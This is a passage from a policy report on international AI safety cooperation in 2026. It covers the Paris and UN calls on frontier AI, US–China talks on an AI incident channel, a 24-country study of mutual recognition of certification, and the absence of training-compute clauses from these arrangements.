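The call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The lack of binding rules is a particular problem for recognition, because accepting a foreign result means treating it as meeting a requirement at home. If a country's standards are voluntary, it may have no such requirement.

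The most important missing signatories are the United States and China. BetaKit reports that neither government signed, and that Google and Meta did not either. The US Treasury secretary did attend the meeting, according to a French presidency statement reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This matches the example of countries A and B if A's company signs but its government does not. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to admit evaluators, but they cannot promise that the United States will supervise those evaluators or punish false statements to them.

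### Plans for new institutions

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is more ambitious but commits its signatories to less. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched it at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries and the European Union as the first signatories, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

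The call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The institution might one day certify countries or developers, as in the proposals for an international AI organisation, and would then reach step five.

They also want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. If governments required this by law, they would have a practical reason to recognise each other's tests, because a developer would otherwise have to repeat the same test for each government.

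Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body whose purposes include promoting "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. This aim is too general to commit anyone to a test method, and the study mentions no power to test or certify models. As a permanent organisation, the body could take on such work later.

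If the Call for Control also produces an institution, the two institutions could have different members and standards. A developer's certification under one might not be recognized under the other, and governments would need another agreement to connect them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue about AI risks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House described the outcome similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

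The governments have not explained how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, an adviser on China and technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on.

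The United States has not done the first of these nationally. Illinois, for example, will receive incident reports under its own law, but a state office is not the obvious body to contact the Chinese government.

Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would still be step one, though it could lead to step two if both sides liked the same methods.

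Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough but, according to the Chinese account, promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

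None of these accounts mentions an agreement on evaluation. The principle on military decisions could matter a great deal, but it does not cover commercial developers' practices, and neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

Recognition would require American developers to open their records to evaluators China trusts, and Trump has ruled out anything of the kind. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. The two countries also distrust each other over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips. China would have little reason to give a full list of its chips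 to a government that is trying to limit how many it has.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

### What the study of 24 countries measured

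In their November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of 24 countries, or at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The indicator does not measure how many countries recognise each other's AI certificates.

It combines six yes-or-no questions. In short, they ask whether:

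1. the national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement
2. the country has a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement that involves AI
3. it has a way to handle cross-border complaints or disputes about AI
4. it has taken part in a joint investigation, or similar cooperation on AI, since 2024
5. its courts or regulators have ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024
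6. it has compliance reviews or market access rules for AI services from abroad.

Only the first question is about recognition, and it concerns the general accreditation network, not AI in particular. None of the questions is about whether the country accepts a foreign certificate for an AI model or developer. The sixth may count the opposite of recognition, since a country that makes every foreign service pass its own review would qualify.

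The grading makes the figure even harder to interpret. Countries receive a grade from S, the highest, to D, and the study treats S and A as relatively stable. To get an A, a country needs a yes on the fourth and fifth questions and on either the third or the sixth. A country could therefore get an A by investigating an AI company jointly with a neighbour, fining a foreign provider and reviewing foreign services, without recognising any other country's certification. Another could belong to the accreditation network and have several AI cooperation agreements, but get a D because it had done none of the rest.

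The study's other results are more informative about the lower steps. Fourteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, working on standards and sharing evaluation methods. Only seven had them for exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. So governments seem readier to cooperate on standards and methods than to prepare for emergencies together. The study counted only public evidence up to 31 August 2026, before the Call for Control, the Paris call and the renewed UK–Canada partnership.

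Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing institute, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, and experts from BSI and the French organisation SaferAI. China is one of the countries assessed, and some of the contributing companies are subject to the rules the study grades. The study publishes its questions and grading rules, so other researchers can repeat the assessment.

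The study sensibly suggests that countries begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The network of AI safety institutes has done the first two, but the study does not propose a date or conditions for the third.

### Allies, rivals and the missing compute clause

Allies have gone further than rivals on testing. Britain and the United States jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, while the United States and China have not even agreed on what to test. The difference is smaller on incidents. The United States and China have decided to create a dedicated channel, whereas the Paris signatories promised to share information but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Two rivals have reason to want such a channel because either might mistake an accident for an attack.

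Allies could reach step four with a fairly short agreement. If Canada required developers to test their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, it could agree to accept a report from the British institute, provided that the tests covered the exact version on sale in Canada and used agreed settings, and that the report came with the code and transcripts. The agreement would also need an expiry date for each result, a duty to report corrections and a right for Canada to repeat some of the tests. Canada would have to adopt the testing requirement and have a regulator willing to rely on British work, but no new technology would be needed.

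The Paris call, the text of the UK–Canada partnership and Canada's announcement of its memorandum with South Korea do not mention training compute. Neither do press accounts of the Call for Control and the US–China talks. On training, the Paris call mainly asks that developers be able to shut a model down while it is being trained. Under the Call for Control, governments would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but a training compute certificate could not show whether a model had crossed it.

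Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also define frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold. Their suggestion closest to this report's subject is that countries explore "hardware attestation", in which chips provide evidence of their own state or work.

The omission is odd, because allies could check a compute claim more easily than most claims about safety practices. The EU and South Korea could immediately use shared figures, since both have compute thresholds in law and apply them to foreign developers. The model in A's certificate was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An itemised total from A's auditors would help the European Commission confirm that the EU's strictest duties apply to the model, and help the Korean ministry confirm that it is below Korea's threshold. As published or reported, none of the seven arrangements provides for A to send them that total, so each regulator would have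 to ask the developer.
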